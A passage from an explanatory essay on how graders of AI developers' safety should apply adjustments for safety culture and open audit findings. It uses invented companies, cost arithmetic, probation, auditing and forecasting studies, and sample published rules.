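ceiling first: min(5, 6) − 1 = 4, a C-

The formula applies the adjustment before the ceiling, mainly so that the ceiling still holds at the end. If the ceiling came first, an upward adjustment could lift a company above it, as happens to American nursing homes with a record of abuse. The drawback is that Maple gets a C with or without the retaliation, so two separate failures lower its grade no more than one would. A grader who finds that too lenient can set a lower ceiling for companies with both problems, which is clearer than letting the penalties add up by accident.

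Rounding can cancel an adjustment altogether. Suppose the grader takes points off the score instead of moving the letter. Most neighbouring letters on this scale are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so a step might be worth 0.3:

2.6 − 0.3 = 2.3, still a C+

Maple would keep its letter, while a company with 2.5 points and the same record would drop to a C. Rounding to the nearest letter causes a different problem. Maple's 2.6 is closest to 2.7, so it would start at B- and drop one step to C+. Rounding down first and then lowering the letter by one step gives Maple a C. This method is the easiest to explain, because every company above an F that receives the adjustment loses exactly one step.

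### A good culture with weak controls

Aspen, also invented, has the opposite profile. Independent reviewers interviewed 60 of its employees and found no retaliation, and its engineers have twice delayed a launch over safety concerns. But Aspen protects its models poorly against theft and has never tested whether its safeguards work. Its base score is 1.8, a C-, and its audit arrangements deserve the same score. The assessors want to raise its grade by two steps for culture.

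| Rule | Sum | Aspen | Maple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixed weight | 0.925 × 1.8 + 0.025 × 4.3 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 1.86 | C- | C+ |
| Free panel judgement | (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.7) ÷ 5 = 2.14 | C | C- |
| One step either way | C- + min(2, 1) = C | C | C |
| One step down only | C- + 0 = C- | C- | C |
| Ceiling of C while a finding is open | No open finding, so no change | C- | C |

When the grade can move one step either way, Aspen can get the same grade as Maple, although Aspen's controls are much weaker. Aspen gains a step and Maple loses one, which closes a gap of two. In general, a rule that allows *u* steps up and *d* steps down can close a gap of *u* + *d* steps. With a limit of two steps each way, Aspen would get a C+ and Maple a C-.

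Whether that is wrong depends on what good culture does for safety. Culture makes existing controls more reliable but can't do much where there are none. Aspen's staff would probably report a break-in promptly, for example, but that wouldn't keep the thief out. Aspen's defenders could reply that a company whose engineers can stop a launch will probably fix its weak controls sooner. That may well be true, and it would be a good reason to expect a higher grade next year, but not to tell readers that Aspen already manages its risks as well as Maple does.

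So an upward adjustment lets reputation substitute for safeguards, within the limit. A grader could prevent most of this by raising only companies with a base grade of C+ or better. Aspen would stay at C-, while a company with decent controls and an excellent culture could rise from C+ to B-.

### Should good evidence be able to raise a grade?

There are good reasons to let judgements about safety culture raise a grade. If they can only lower it, a company gets no credit for paying for an independent reporting channel or delaying a launch because an engineer objected. The grader also ignores useful information, because the company's test results are more believable when its staff are known to speak up.

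A one-way rule also pushes grades down when assessors make honest mistakes. Suppose a company's culture is ordinary, so the right adjustment is zero. A third of the time the assessors judge it one step too harshly, a third of the time one step too kindly, and otherwise correctly. The average adjustment is:

one step either way: (−1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0

one step down only: (−1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = −1/3 of a step

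One answer is that graders may already assume good conduct when they set the base grade, as they seem to on the nuclear event scale. But a grader who relies on this has to say so, and it is hard to believe that graders make that assumption when they set the base grade by reading policies.

The largest test of adjustments that nearly all go one way comes from American probation. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under federal supervision after a conviction. Each had a risk score that officers could override. Officers did so for about 11% of the people, almost always towards greater risk. For the people with overrides, predictive accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.56, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

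One kind of override reduced accuracy more than the other. When officers used their discretion, they usually moved people up by one level, and accuracy fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. A separate policy let officers raise the level of people with convictions for sex offences, and officers put 93% of the people they moved under it in the highest category. Accuracy for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51, because nearly everyone in it had the same rating. A ceiling on companies' grades can also make them harder to tell apart if it applies to many companies at once.

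The probation results may be somewhat unfair to the officers. Closer supervision could have prevented some arrests, which would make a correct warning look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues point out that the overall rearrest rate was the same under the original and the adjusted levels, but the rates had to match because they cover the same people. The study also counts any rearrest, whereas an officer may have been worried about a rare but terrible crime. Graders of AI developers similarly worry about rare but terrible events. Even so, the study is a strong warning against assuming that erring towards caution does no harm.

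The main argument against upward adjustment is that companies can stage good evidence, for instance by hiring an agreeable auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but independent checks found that 59% did.

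The researchers then changed the rules for 233 of the 473 plants in the study. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had engineers repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Those who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. This is a serious argument against trusting good news that a company has paid for, but it also shows that a grader can make good news much more reliable. The main difficulty in applying these methods to safety culture is that nobody can recheck it with an instrument.

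Studies of business forecasting also partly support those who oppose raising grades. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that upward adjustments to company forecasts were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often went in the wrong direction. They suspected a general bias towards optimism. In *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023), however, upward adjustments were associated with lower error on average. That experiment's data included many sales promotions, when demand does rise.

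Together, these results suggest that whether adjustments should raise or lower a grade depends on what the base grade leaves out. A base grade that comes from company documents probably leaves out more bad news than good, since companies write the documents. That favours downward adjustments for most developers. But if a developer has careful habits and a thin framework, its base grade leaves out good news, and a rule that only allows downward adjustments can't correct that.

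### When a wrongly high grade costs more

The choice between the two rules also depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a favourable report on a developer's culture arrives, and the developer deserves either its present grade or one step more. Let *p* be the chance that it deserves the higher grade, *H* the cost of a grade that is wrongly high and *L* the cost of one that is wrongly low. The expected costs are:

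raising the grade: (1 − *p*) × *H*

leaving it: *p* × *L*

Raising the grade is expected to do less harm if *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*H* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the grader needs to be more than 50% sure. If a wrongly high grade is four times as bad as a wrongly low one, she needs to be more than 80% sure.

To see what a favourable report is worth, suppose 40% of developers have an excellent culture and always get a good report, and half of the others manage to stage one. The chance that a good report is deserved is:

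0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

If verification stopped 80% of the staged reports, as the new rules in Gujarat did with false passes, only 10% of the other developers would get one:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 87%

With *L* set at 1, the costs are:

| Favourable report | Cost of a wrongly high grade | Expected cost of raising | Expected cost of leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 4 | 1.71 | 0.57 | Leave |
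| Unverified | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | Raise |
| Verified | 4 | 0.52 | 0.87 | Raise |
| Verified | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | Raise |

On these invented figures, a ban on upward adjustment makes sense only when the evidence is easy to stage and a wrongly high grade is much worse than a wrongly low one. Good verification removes the case for a ban unless a wrongly high grade is more than about 6.7 times as bad.

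Nobody has measured how much harm a wrongly high or wrongly low grade does for AI developers, and the harm depends on what people do with the grade. If a government inspected highly graded companies less often, a wrongly high grade could let a dangerous failure go unnoticed, and *H* might be enormous. If the grade mostly produces headlines, the harms from the two mistakes are closer in size. A wrongly low grade can then do real damage by leading companies to conclude that a good culture earns them nothing.

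By the same arithmetic, if a wrongly high grade does four times as much harm as a wrongly low one, the grader should lower a grade as soon as she is more than 20% sure that the company deserves it. She would then often punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Companies would have good reason to call that unfair and stop cooperating, and the calculation includes neither the unfairness nor the lost cooperation. The difference in harm can justify requiring less proof to lower a grade than to raise one, but the grader should be far more than 20% sure before she publicly accuses a company of retaliation.

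### Definitions to publish, with sample wording

A company should be able to tell from the published rules what would change its grade. The wording below is for a scheme that allows one step down and one verified step up, and sets a ceiling. A grader that does not allow upward adjustments can delete the second sentence under "Limits" and the sentence on increases under "Expiry".

| What to define | Sample wording |
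|---|---|
| Evidence | We count court rulings, findings by auditors who are independent of the developer, and accounts from at least two people with direct knowledge if documents support them. We do not count rumours or the amount of press coverage. |
| What is already in the base grade | We do not adjust a grade for a fact that has already changed the base grade. Beside each adjustment we list the base criteria on the same subject and explain what the new evidence adds. |
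| Who decides | Three assessors who did not set the base grade judge each fact separately and then vote. Nobody takes part who has worked for, advised or invested in the developer in the past three years. |
| Limits | All qualitative factors together may lower a grade by one step at most. They may raise it by one step at most, and only if the base grade is C+ or better and an independent examiner has verified the evidence. A step is one place on the letter scale, and we count it after rounding down. While a serious audit finding is open, the final grade cannot be higher than C. |
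| Missing evidence | If we have no evidence, we make no adjustment and print "not assessed". If a developer refuses a reasonable request for access, we lower its grade by one step and print "access refused". |
| Expiry | A reduction ends after 24 months without a new confirmed case, or once the developer grants the access it refused. An increase ends after 12 months unless an examiner renews it. A ceiling ends when the auditor closes the finding. |
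| Appeal | We send the developer our reasons 30 days before publication, without details that could identify a source. Two people who took no part in the decision hear any appeal and publish their answer. |
| The unadjusted grade | Wherever we print a final grade, we also print the base grade, the adjustment and any ceiling. |

Graders need a test for whether an outside evaluator is independent. The Future of Life Institute now asks developers whether each evaluator has financial ties to them, has governance ties to them or depends on them commercially, and a grader could use the same three questions to decide whose findings count.

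The rule about the base grade is probably the hardest to apply. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, advises forecasters to adjust only for important information that the model lacks. But a quarter of the probation officers' discretionary overrides cited substance abuse, which the risk score already covered. Maple's ban on retaliation earned points in the base grade. The engineers' accounts are new evidence that the ban doesn't work, so the assessors may count them.

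Judging each fact separately should make assessors' decisions more accurate. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, cites a study in which people were better at setting the size of an adjustment after breaking the judgement into easier tasks. Maple's assessors could ask whether the dismissals followed the objections, whether senior managers knew, and whether other staff stopped speaking up.

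The sample limits don't allow half-step changes to the grade. Fildes and colleagues found that larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. If the evidence doesn't justify a whole step, the grader should leave the grade unchanged and describe the concern in words.

The label "not assessed" keeps readers from mistaking missing evidence for bad conduct. The penalty for refusing access is as large as the penalty for a bad finding, so that developers gain nothing by refusing.

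Expiry dates matter because people tend to repeat their adjustments. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* reports that forecasters who adjusted the first estimate of growth in one direction tended to adjust later estimates the same way. An assessor who marked Maple down last year may do so again out of habit, but with a fixed expiry date she has to look for new evidence. Under the sample wording, increases expire sooner because a culture can deteriorate quickly after a change of management but usually recovers slowly.

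In a case like Maple's, an appeal can endanger the people who spoke. The company is entitled to know what it is accused of, but it may recognise them from the details, and it is accused of punishing people like them. If the assessors have to withhold so much that the company can't answer properly, they should make no adjustment and say that they hold evidence they can't publish safely.

Maple's full entry would read "C (base C+, one step down for retaliation; ceiling of C, audit finding open)". Many newspapers will print only the C, but the full entry lets researchers check the adjustments later. The grader should also date and explain every change to the rules. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that without a log of changes to developers' frameworks and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.
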